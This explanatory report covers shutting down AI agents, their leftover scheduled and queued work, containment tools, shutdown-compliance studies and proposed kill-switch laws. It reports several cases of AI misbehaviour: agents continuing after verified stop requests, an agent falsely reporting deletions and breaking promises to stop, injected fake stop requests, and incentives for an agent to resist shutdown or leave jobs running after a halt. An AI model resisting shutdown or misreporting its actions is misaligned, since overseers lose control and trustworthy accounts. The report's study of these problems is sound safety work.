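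Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the starting machine's count returns to zero only if all the work has ended, and that it does so within a finite number of steps after the work ends. The proof holds even when machines pass tasks round in a circle. In the example with the two empty reports, the queue system would still have D = 1 for the travelling reminder, so the verifier would know that something was unfinished.

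The method works only if every machine returns signals, which ordinary mail providers and schedulers don't do for an agent. The machine that started the work must also still be running to receive them. An agent's harness may no longer exist by then, so the operator's shutdown program should collect the signals.

### Counting messages

*Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) presents several methods that count messages instead. They work even if messages take a long time or arrive out of order. In principle, the work has ended if every system is idle and the total number of messages sent equals the total received. But there is no way to read every counter at the same instant, and readings taken at different times can mislead:

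1. The verifier reads system A, which is idle and has sent 0 messages and received 0.
2. System B sends A a job. A starts the job and sends B a progress message, which B receives.
3. The verifier reads B, which is now idle and has sent 1 message and received 1.

The totals match and each system was idle when the verifier read its count, yet A is still working. The verifier can avoid this error by counting twice and declaring the work finished only if the total sent in the second count equals the total received in the first. Here the second count finds two messages sent, but the first found only one received, so the work had not ended.

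### Why idle systems are not enough

These methods assume that an idle machine becomes active again only when a message arrives. A cron daemon breaks this assumption. The machine may be idle at 09:00 with no messages on their way to it, but the daemon will still start the nightly job at 02:00. The verifier could count each stored timer as unfinished work, provided every scheduler reports its timers. A daily job would then count as unfinished until somebody removed it, which is the correct result for a shutdown.

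Shared systems cause the opposite problem. A queue consumer that also serves other programs may never be idle, even if the halted agent's last message left the queue hours ago. The operator needs to confirm only that nothing can still produce an effect under the halted agent's authority, not that the consumer is idle.

### How Zhu and Wang's protocol establishes quiescence

Zhu and Wang designed their protocol to establish this. It begins with the root, which is the original grant of authority. In the invoicing example, the root is the company's permission for the agent to handle invoices, and everything the agent delegates depends on it. If the current epoch is 7, the protocol works as follows:

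1. **The cut.** The operator's program permanently records that epoch 7 has ended. In the same transaction, it freezes two lists. The manifest names every system that could hold the agent's work, every system where that work could have an effect, and every kind of connection between them. The other list, which can be called T, contains the identifiers of all items that one system has sent to another under epoch 7.
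2. **The fences.** Each receiving system learns of the cut and installs its fence against epoch 7.
3. **The reports.** After installing its fence, each system scans its records and signs a report. The report covers any remaining work, effects accepted before the fence, items sent and received, and anything the system can't determine.
4. **The matching.** Let S be the identifiers in the sending records and R the identifiers with a recorded outcome. An outcome is acceptance by a system on the manifest, refusal by a fence, or expiry under an enforced time limit. The protocol requires **S = T = R**, with exactly one outcome for each item.
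5. **The verdict.** A verifier combines the reports.

The reminder travelling between the queue and the gateway would appear in S but not in R, so the verifier would detect it. Comparing identifiers is also safer than comparing totals, which can still match if one message is lost and another is counted twice.

A verdict of quiescence is still possible when an effect was accepted before the fence, provided there is a receipt for it. Zhu and Wang treat later delivery or settlement as part of the same effect. A bank transfer accepted at 08:59 could therefore settle the next day even though the verdict at 09:10 was "quiescent". The operator should read the list of receipts along with the verdict, because earlier effects may still become visible outside the system, and the verdict doesn't mean that they have been reversed.

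When the system switches some of the agent's work to another valid authority, it must make the switch in a single recorded step, without changing the task or widening what it may do. In Zhu and Wang's tests, work that could run under either permission A or permission B continued after a switch from A to B. Their program refused work that needed both permissions but came with only B.

### Quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate

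The verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- **Not quiescent** means that it has evidence of remaining work, an item in transit, or an effect accepted after a fence.
- **Indeterminate** means that it knows of no such problem, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
- **Quiescent** means that the evidence is complete and everything in it is accounted for.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If one system reports a live job and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the operator knows there is a specific job to cancel.

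Waiting never changes an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one, so an unreachable system can block a quiescent verdict indefinitely. This is inconvenient for an operator who wants to restart a halted agent or close an incident, but if a missing response counted as success, a quiescent verdict would not be evidence that the work had stopped.

### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that a verdict of "quiescent" is correct if nine assumptions hold. Two further assumptions, that the work is finite and that every system eventually responds, affect only whether that verdict is reached.

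The most demanding of the nine is a complete manifest. It lists systems and connections rather than individual jobs, so it is easier to maintain than a full inventory. The proof still holds if a cron job is unknown, as long as the cron system is on the manifest and its scan is complete, but a missing system invalidates it. If the agent copied itself to an unlisted rented server, every listed system could report accurately and the verdict could be "quiescent" while the server kept acting on systems with no fence.

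A company that restricts its agents' network access can start the manifest from the list of permitted addresses, since the agents can't send work directly to any others. The company then has to find out where the system at each address can send work, and do the same for each system it finds.

Other assumptions require changes to the systems. Each receiving system must process its fence and incoming requests in one definite order. Identifiers must be unique and stay the same when a system retries. Records must survive a crash, and each piece of work must show which authority it depends on. After the cut, no system may create new transfers under the old epoch. Software that split one queued job into ten emails after the cut would break this last rule, so the company would have to change it first.

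Zhu and Wang describe what different executors would have to provide. A queue, for example, would need a check at its entrance, a log without gaps and an outcome for every message it accepted. An issuer of credentials would have to account for any further credentials derived from the agent's. Few commercial services probably offer all this today, so an operator who applied the protocol strictly would probably see "indeterminate" often. Even so, the reports would identify which system lacked evidence, which is more useful than a dashboard that shows "stopped".

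### Results of the checking program

Zhu and Wang tested their program in 17 runs, including the late-effect runs described earlier. Eleven runs ended in a verdict on the agent's authority. The verdict was quiescent in six runs, not quiescent in three and indeterminate in two. In the two indeterminate runs, a system either had no fence or gave no usable evidence. Of the six runs that did not end in a verdict, two used cancellation alone and four tested whether the program would refuse improper operations, such as reopening a transfer that had already ended.

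The separate checker, which shares no code with the main program, rebuilt each decision from the logs and agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 altered logs, even though the researchers had recalculated the digital fingerprints after each change to hide the tampering. One alteration moved a sending record to after the cut, and others inserted details from a different run.

This is good evidence that the checker follows the protocol's rules and doesn't simply compare fingerprints, but the checker worked only from logs, not live services.

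### Verdicts on the invoicing agent's six items

Suppose the operator halts the invoicing agent at 09:00 and a verifier checks its leftover work at 09:10. Every system involved can supply the necessary evidence except the payment provider, which offers no way to look up, list or cancel payments.

| Item | Evidence at 09:10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Payment request | The company's gateway forwarded it at 08:59:58; no answer has come back | Indeterminate |
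| (b) Nightly cron job | The listed entry is gone, but a search finds a second entry in another file | Not quiescent |
| (c) 3,000 reminders | The mail gateway accepted 20 before its fence and refused 2,980; all identifiers match | Quiescent |
| (d) Email due at 17:00 | The mail provider's record shows that the operator cancelled it | Quiescent |
| (e) Webhook for overdue invoices | The accounts team wants it to continue; the system has switched it to the team's own permission, which is sufficient | Quiescent |
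| (f) Late fee | The workflow engine shows the workflow as terminated, with no child workflow or schedule | Quiescent |

The overall verdict is "not quiescent" because of the second cron entry. The agent had created it through a script, so it wasn't in the inventory. The operator deletes it, makes sure no copy of the job is running, and has the verifier check again. The overall verdict then changes to "indeterminate" because the payment is still unresolved.

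A bank statement may later show that the payment went through. If it doesn't, the request could still be waiting at the provider, which might also hold other payments that the agent scheduled. The operator can ask the provider for a signed statement of every request it has received and what happened to each.

If the provider won't supply one, Zhu and Wang's rules allow the operator to contain the problem but not to change the verdict to quiescent. For example, the operator could ask the company's bank to refuse further withdrawals by this provider. A late payment would then fail, but so would legitimate payments through the same provider.

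## Choosing what to cancel and what to let finish

Once an operator knows what work an agent left behind, there may be good reason to let some of it finish, even if cancelling everything looks more cautious. Some tasks do more harm half done than finished, and people may still need some of the work.

### When cancelling does harm

A bank transfer debits one account and then credits another. If an operator cancels it between the two steps, the money has left the first account but not reached the second. When both accounts are at the same bank, a single database transaction can prevent this, but two separate banks do not share a database.

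A half-done data migration carries a similar risk, because it leaves some customer records in the old database and some in the new one. Any program that reads only one database will miss the records in the other.

Cancelling can also do harm even when no task is half done. An agent may have scheduled an email that tells maintenance staff to disconnect a machine before they open it. If the operator cancels the email, every system stays in a consistent state, but the staff never receive the warning.

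For each item, the operator has to find out whether the work can stop at its current point without leaving records in conflict, and whether anybody still wants the result. Whether the result is still wanted often depends on why the operator halted the agent. If the halt was for routine maintenance, most of the agent's work is probably sound, but if the agent had been working from false data, all the work that used that data is suspect.

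### Immediate stops, grace periods, draining and compensation

| Method | What happens to unfinished work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | It ends at its current point | Half-done changes |
| Grace period | It has a fixed time to finish or tidy up before a forced stop | Harmful work continues for that time |
| Draining | The executor takes no new work but finishes what it already has | Every waiting item takes effect |
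| Compensation | New actions offset the steps already completed | The new actions can fail or do harm themselves |

A grace period must be longer than a step to guarantee that the step can finish. Suppose the migration copies records in batches that take 20 seconds each and checks for a stop after each batch. A 30-second grace period always lets the current batch finish. If each batch takes 120 seconds and the stop arrives at a random moment, the current batch finishes in time in only a quarter of cases (30 ÷ 120), and the forced stop interrupts it in the rest.

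The time a queue takes to drain depends on whether new messages keep arriving. A queue with B messages and consumers that handle r per second empties in B ÷ r seconds. If other programs keep adding *a* messages per second, the time rises to B ÷ (r − *a*), and the queue never empties if *a* is as large as r. The operator therefore has to block new messages first. Draining suits a planned shutdown, in which the waiting work is wanted, but it is the wrong method for a queue full of mistakes.

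Some agent frameworks offer a similar choice for the agent's own loop. According to Zhan and colleagues, developers using OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a streamed run immediately or after the current turn. Waiting avoids cutting off a tool call, but one turn may contain several calls, and all of them can then take effect.

### Sagas and their compensating steps

The standard method of compensation comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses transactions that hold parts of a database for a long time and delay shorter ones. It proposes dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that either all the smaller transactions complete or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

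Suppose an agent handles an order in three steps: it reserves the goods (T1), charges the customer's card (T2) and books a courier (T3). The developer writes a compensating step for each, such as releasing the goods (C1) and refunding the card (C2). If the operator stops the saga after the second step, the full sequence is

**T1, T2, C2, C1.**

The compensating steps usually run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. They don't fully restore the earlier state. The customer's statement still shows a charge and a refund, and another customer may have gone elsewhere while the goods were reserved. Some steps have no real compensation. Once somebody has read an email, for example, the company can only send a correction.

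The refund and the release of the goods are new actions, and they happen after the stop. This has several consequences for a shutdown:

- **Something has to run them.** If the operator kills the only worker, the compensating steps don't start. Terminating a Temporal workflow has the same result, whereas cancelling it gives the workflow's code a chance to run them.
- **They need valid authority.** A fence that refuses requests from epoch 7 will also refuse a refund stamped 7. The operator should issue a separate permission that covers only the listed compensating steps and expires soon afterwards.
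- **They need to know what happened.** Refunding a charge that never went through gives money away, so a program has to settle the status of an unanswered request before compensating for it.
- **They can fail partway.** Each one needs its own request key so that a program can safely try it again.

If a developer wrote these compensating steps in advance, the model makes no decisions during the clean-up. But if the model works them out itself, the agent is still running, and the operator has only given it a different task.

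Finishing a task is sometimes safer than reversing it. A migration that has moved 95% of the records may need two more minutes to finish but half an hour to reverse. Here, too, the operator is allowing new effects after the stop, so someone other than the agent should approve them.

### The choice for the reminders and the payment

The reminders in item (c) are independent of each other, so stopping between two of them leaves nothing half done, and sending a payment reminder an hour late does little harm. Pausing the consumer is therefore a good first step, whatever the reason for the halt.

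If the operator halted the agent for maintenance, the consumer can then resume and drain the queue. If the reminders contain wrong amounts, the operator discards the 1,800 still queued after the 09:02 pause and sends correction emails for the 1,200 already sent, taking the addresses from the mail provider's delivery log rather than the agent's own list. A person should read a few corrections before the rest go out, because an error in them would be a second mistake to the same customers.

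The payment in item (a) cannot be paused. Suppose the agent also marked the supplier's invoice as paid in the company's accounts just before it sent the payment. The accounts are now correct only if the payment goes through. If someone marks the invoice as unpaid straight away and the payment then goes through, the next payment run could pay the supplier again.

The operator should label the entry "unsettled", which blocks further payments, and wait for the provider's answer. If the provider refused the payment, the operator marks the invoice as unpaid. If the payment went through and was correct, the entry can stand. If it went through by mistake, the operator requests a refund and changes the entry only after the refund arrives.

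### Selective containment in a smart home

When several agents are running, an operator may have only seconds to choose what to cancel, and one agent's false output may already have reached the others. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to make this choice automatically. It records what each agent has read. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock searches this record for all the work that used the output and stops only that work.

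They tested it on a smart-home service with three agents. A planner writes a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant answers users' questions, switches a desk lamp on request and remembers earlier conversations. A third agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. The researchers put a false entry in the schedule, so everything the assistant did after reading it was tainted, meaning it might rest on false information.

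In the late-alert tests, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, seven tainted lamp commands had typically taken effect and could not be recalled. The table gives average counts per run for what happened after the alert.

| Response | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers | Commands from the third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
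| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

When the alert came after the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the source achieved nothing, because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory. Stopping the team protected the lamp but shut down the assistant. Full quarantine, which pauses every tainted task, had the same effect in this service. The optimised cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp, so users still got answers, but tainted ones. None of these measures produced a correct answer. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the planner's output worked best, with no tainted commands and all 45 answers correct.

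Clearing the queues would have prevented at most one of the 76 harmful effects that were still preventable when the alert fired, because the agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from tasks that had not yet run, so there was no message or scheduled job to delete.

The optimised cut shows how timing enters the choice. Airlock gives each possible intervention a cost, based mainly on the healthy work it would interrupt, and looks for the cheapest set that separates the tainted work from every protected effect. It counts an intervention only if

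**current time + 0.05 s + control delay < earliest time of the effect,**

where the control delay is the time Airlock expects a command to need, normally 0.4 seconds. The estimate can be wrong, and at the busiest site the slowest 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or more. Airlock can therefore hold more work than it needs to at first, and it releases the surplus only after every site has confirmed the stop. When the researchers added a four-second delay, a version that ignored deadlines let a tainted effect through in one of 12 runs, while the full version let none through.

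Selective containment had a clearer advantage in other tests. In a physical installation, language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms from a shared calendar that contained a false booking. Neither form of Airlock, full quarantine or the optimised cut, let a wrong command through after the alert. When the false booking had reached every room's agent, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

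In a set of test workflows, cancelling only the faulty agent through the Agent2Agent protocol prevented all late tainted effects in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 runs but kept none of the healthy work at risk. Full quarantine also prevented them in all 42 and kept a median of 83% of that work, and the optimised cut kept 100%. Rolling LangGraph back to a point before the fault prevented the tainted effects too, but it repeated 25 external actions.

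### Where Airlock failed

In a larger test, Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two machines. Airlock could not confirm that it had contained the fault in any of the 22 runs, and tainted effects occurred after the alert in 21 of them. The sites' records reached the central program up to about 90 seconds late on average, long after many of the effects had occurred. Airlock never wrongly reported success or released a hold early. The researchers put their prototype's limit at roughly ten agents on three machines.

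Airlock is also designed for agents that make mistakes but do not try to evade it. If an agent deliberately passed information through an unrecorded route, Airlock could not trace it. Most of the tests used alerts that named the true source of the fault. When an alert identified only a later symptom, Airlock contained 27 of 36 runs and failed in all nine runs of one workflow, where the source had also fed other branches. Operators will often see the symptom first, so the results with alerts that named the source are probably better than a company could expect.

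### Asking the agent to clear up

Airlock has to reconstruct what the agents did, while an agent's own conversation record may already show this, including why it created a job, which steps it had finished and which customers were waiting. An operator could therefore ask the agent to clean up before halting it. But the agent would then need working tools and credentials for longer, the fault that led to the halt may also affect the clean-up, and the operator would have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

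*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes a clean-up that went wrong. A researcher had emailed the agent Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so, with the researcher's approval, it reset the whole email account on its own machine and announced that the secret was gone. The reset had removed Ash's access to its mail, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to restore Ash's access by hand.

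In another case, a researcher pressed Ash to leave a chat server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but it answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. It could not have kept this promise because it had no way to mute the chat. It also said that it had deleted its records about a person, although the details remained in the current conversation. These cases, too, come from deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, so they don't show how often false reports occur, but one is enough to show that an operator should not close an incident on the agent's word.

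### Whether agents stop when told to

A clean-up period also relies on the agent using the time to wind down rather than to finish its task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether agents stop work when asked. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work at chosen points, inserted a stop request and recorded the model's next response. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine.

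The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on repairing software, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout.

Some models confirmed the signature and continued anyway. In the software tests, 14.4% of non-compliant responses cited the task being nearly finished as a reason. One model, Kimi K3, put off a verified shutdown because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". A model that reasons this way could easily use a grace period to keep working on the task. Most non-compliant responses in the software and command-line tests contained only the next command and no refusal, so a harness that watches for refusals would miss them.

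Without the signature, Qwen's rate on command-line tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23.0%. An attacker can also exploit an agent's readiness to stop. When the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or query result, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 tests, while Qwen obeyed it in none.

These figures describe only the models' replies. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands the models proposed, and point out that a reply agreeing to terminate doesn't prove that a process has ended for good. They did not test whether a model would cancel its scheduled jobs. A harness can end the loop without the model's agreement, so even a rate of 47.5% doesn't mean that nearly half of all stops would fail. The rate matters when the operator relies on the agent's cooperation, as in a clean-up.

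### Subagents that obey shutdown, and cron jobs that cannot

An agent could make clean-up easier by creating only work that the operator can stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a theoretical study of agents that accept correction, includes a similar condition. Such an agent should create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it could comply with its own shutdown while an agent it had created kept running.

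Soares and colleagues study an agent that chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score. It is scored on its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and on shutting down if somebody does. If the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by preventing the press. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by causing the press. Making the two values equal removes both incentives in their simplest example, but it gives the agent no particular reason to make its helpers obey the button. Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring rule that met all their conditions. By the same reasoning, an agent that scores only for completed tasks can gain from a scheduled job that completes the task after the halt.

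The condition does not literally apply to a cron job, which makes no choices and so cannot obey or resist a command, but its purpose does. A job that the operator's stop cannot reach has the same effect as a disobedient helper. A developer can build a check for the stop into a simple job. The first line of the nightly job in item (b) could look up the agent's epoch in the central record and exit if the operator has ended that epoch or if the record is unavailable. The gateway that creates jobs for the agent could refuse any job without this line. A cron job that starts a language model with a saved prompt creates a new agent, so the original condition applies in full.

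If every job exited at a stop, the safety email would again reach nobody. Soares and colleagues note that defining safe shutdown behaviour is a difficult problem in its own right. *Human Control* (2023) includes avoiding harm to users among the goals of a good shutdown. A practical approach is to add a field to each inventory entry that states whether to cancel the job at a stop, let it finish, compensate for it, or hand it over to a named person. A developer or the operator should set the rule for each type of job, because an agent that filled in the field itself could mark everything "finish".

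After the halt, the operator can still ask the model for a list of all the work it arranged and how far each piece had got. To do this, the harness can send the model the conversation record once more with every tool switched off, so that the model can produce only text. In the invoicing example, the list might have included the second cron entry, which was missing from the inventory. The operator still has to check the list against the executors' records, as with any inventory.

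## What laws on AI shutdown require

Laws and bills on AI shutdown would require some companies to be able to halt an AI system, but most don't cover work the system has already handed to others. The closest legal model for handling such work comes from financial trading, where firms must be able to withdraw orders their software has already sent.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14(4)(e), those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

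High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in regulated products. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The invoicing agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that decided which people may buy on credit could.

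The Act doesn't define "safe state". Engineers use the term for machines that are dangerous to switch off at the wrong moment, such as a robot arm that would drop its load if it lost power. On a narrow reading, the duty ends when the AI system itself has halted safely. On a broader reading, a system that has queued 3,000 wrong reminders isn't in a safe state until somebody stops the queue.

The narrow reading fits the wording better because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs, and an ordinary queue consumer or cron daemon doesn't do that. The broader reading is more persuasive when the provider sells the agent and its scheduler as one product, since the scheduler is then part of the system that has to halt. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no regulator has had to choose between the two readings.

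### "Full shutdown" in California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model, or modified version of one, that the developer controls.

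This definition leaves less room for a broad reading than the EU's. A developer could have fully complied with it while every job its model had set up kept running. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. Such a shutdown could have ended programs an agent had left running on the same cluster, but not a cron job on the customer's own server.

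### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, on 23 July 2026. The draft on Lieu's website (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to answer requests), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down such technology". The draft doesn't define "shut down", and no provision mentions scheduled, queued or delegated work.

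The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after a serious incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order. The company would then confirm that it had done so, and the department would check this through audits, operating data or inspections. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

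Suppose the department orders the developer of the invoicing agent's model to stop inference at 09:00. The agent halts because its harness no longer gets responses from the model. The queue consumer still sends its 3,000 reminders, and the email, the nightly job, the webhook and the late fee also go ahead. The developer can truthfully confirm that it complied, and an audit of its servers would support this. Other customers' agents that depend on the model halt at the same time, and each may also leave work that continues.

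Scheduled runs that send the model a saved prompt fail while inference is stopped, but a scheduler that catches up on missed runs may start them when the service returns.

Two other provisions could help with leftover work. The developer would have to notify operators and users of the order where practicable, which would at least prompt the invoicing company to check its queues and schedules. That company would have no duty to check them, because the bill covers only businesses that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, and these could cover leftover work, but the binding rules are due within 90 days and might come first.

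The draft's list of incidents includes interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, so a job that an agent set up to resist a shutdown might itself count as an incident. A program that restarts the agent when it stops responding could count, but a nightly job that the agent created for its ordinary work almost certainly would not.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill might not have covered this breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to third parties.

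On 26 November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Other proposals in Congress and the states

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate. He said it would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, which the company would operate. In September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request, and Kennedy rejected Paul's alternative, a committee to study the risks (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy's description, like the House bill, covers the model but not the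 work it has passed on.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September, is more relevant to leftover work. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the resulting guidelines would tell organisations how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions. An organisation that monitored its agents' actions would have much of the information needed to inventory leftover work, but a list of agents alone would not show their cron jobs.

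States can also act through purchasing. In September, Oregon's governor ordered officials to develop safeguards for buying AI and to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A contract can be more specific than a general law, for example by requiring the seller to cancel every job on its platform when the state stops an agent.

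### Kill functionality in algorithmic trading

Trading firms faced a similar problem before AI agents did. A trading program can send an exchange a resting order, which the exchange holds until somebody accepts the price. If the firm switches off the program, the order can still trade.

Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. Its duty therefore covers orders it has already sent, as well as the algorithm that created them.

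The duty ends at the commit point, which in trading is when the exchange matches an order with a buyer or seller. In 2012 a faulty program at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The loss came from completed trades, which cancelling unexecuted orders could not have reversed.

A companion regulation, 2017/584, also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders at the firm's request if a technical fault prevents the firm from cancelling them itself. The law therefore places a duty on the executor, here the trading venue, as well as on the company that runs the software.

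### Orders that end with the connection

Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which works even when the firm can't send a cancel command:

1. The firm's software and the exchange send each other short heartbeat messages at an agreed interval.
2. If the exchange stops receiving them, it may send a test message and wait briefly for an answer.
3. If none comes, or if the connection closes, the exchange cancels the resting orders that arrived through that connection.
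4. When the firm reconnects, it can find out which orders the exchange cancelled and which had already traded.

This is a form of lease, because an order may stay at the exchange only while the firm is connected. Like other short leases, it can cause accidental stops, so exchanges often make it optional, and some exempt orders that a firm has marked to stay open for several days.

These controls work in trading partly because a firm is connected to a limited number of venues and knows which ones. Each order has an identifier, and the venue's records link it to the firm. Many venues also accept cancel commands in FIX, a common message format that includes a command to cancel a whole group of orders. If a firm has 40,000 resting orders at five venues that support the group command, it may need to send only five messages.

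The exchange also processes cancellations and trades for a given security in a single sequence, so it can tell the firm either that it cancelled the order or that the order had already traded. A well-designed fence can likewise report whether it blocked an action or the action had already happened.

An agent's leftover work usually has none of these advantages. The invoicing agent used a payment provider, a cron daemon, a queue, a mail provider, an invoicing service and a workflow engine, each with its own commands and cut-offs. The reminders could reach the mail provider without any sign that an agent had created them. A law that copied Article 12 word for word would therefore impose a duty that most companies couldn't meet, unless executors first agreed on common identifiers and a common cancel command.

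### Official guidance of 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. One bears directly on leftover work. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should map and restrict "persistence" mechanisms, such as code that relaunches itself or code planted to reopen access later.

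Security specialists treat scheduled tasks as a standard means of persistence, so a cron job that restarts an agent fits this practice well. An email due at 17:00 or a queue of reminders fits poorly, because neither can restart the agent. An organisation could follow the practice carefully and still leave the email and reminders scheduled.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should use single-use infrastructure where possible and send agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted addresses. Destroying the test machine after each run also removes any cron jobs on it. The list of permitted addresses shows which outside systems could have received work directly. Organisations should also have shutdown policies and check that their shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent.

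Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that uses several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report lists revoking credentials and containing agents based on their permissions as areas that need more attention. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. That guidance could explicitly cover queues and schedules.

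The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but leftover work often takes effect at another company. An executive at the security company Mitiga makes this criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He says four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. He adds that the practices' list of what to monitor omits access tokens and service accounts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in wider monitoring, but the criticism is sound for leftover work, because the receiving system's log may be the only record of an effect that occurs after the agent is stopped.

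Alongside the US practices, Lu cites guidance on securing AI testing environments from Australia's cyber-security agency, the Signals Directorate. Lu's own shutdown design does cover delegated and scheduled work, but nobody is required to follow it.

### Whether a shutdown duty is practical

Supporters of a legal duty argue that companies are giving AI systems more independence and that people must keep the ability to stop them. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) makes this case for the House bill. In MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the campaign group ARI endorses the bill as a commonsense safeguard. A legal duty would also reduce a company's commercial incentive to delay a shutdown, because a company that interrupts its own service loses money and may lose customers to a rival that does not.

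Axios reports that OpenAI's staff must pause suspicious agent activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This suggests that AI companies could comply with a law requiring them to halt their own agents. But the invoicing agent's queue would be empty after five minutes, so a stop that took 30 minutes would be too late for that kind of work.

Jason Rebholz, who heads Evoke Security, compares a universal kill switch to shutting down the internet globally and calls it "near impossible to implement today". IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* also discusses whether the software vendor or the customer's technology chief should control the switch. Rebholz's objection to a single switch for all AI is strong, but the House bill only requires each large developer to be able to stop its own systems. The question of control is harder because a vendor can halt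 an agent without knowing which of the customer's tasks are half done, and a customer may not be able to stop jobs on the vendor's servers.

Paul objected in the Senate on grounds of breadth, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds address much of this concern because they exclude most businesses that merely use AI. But they also exclude most of the companies that control leftover work, so a legislator who wanted to cover that work would face Paul's objection again.

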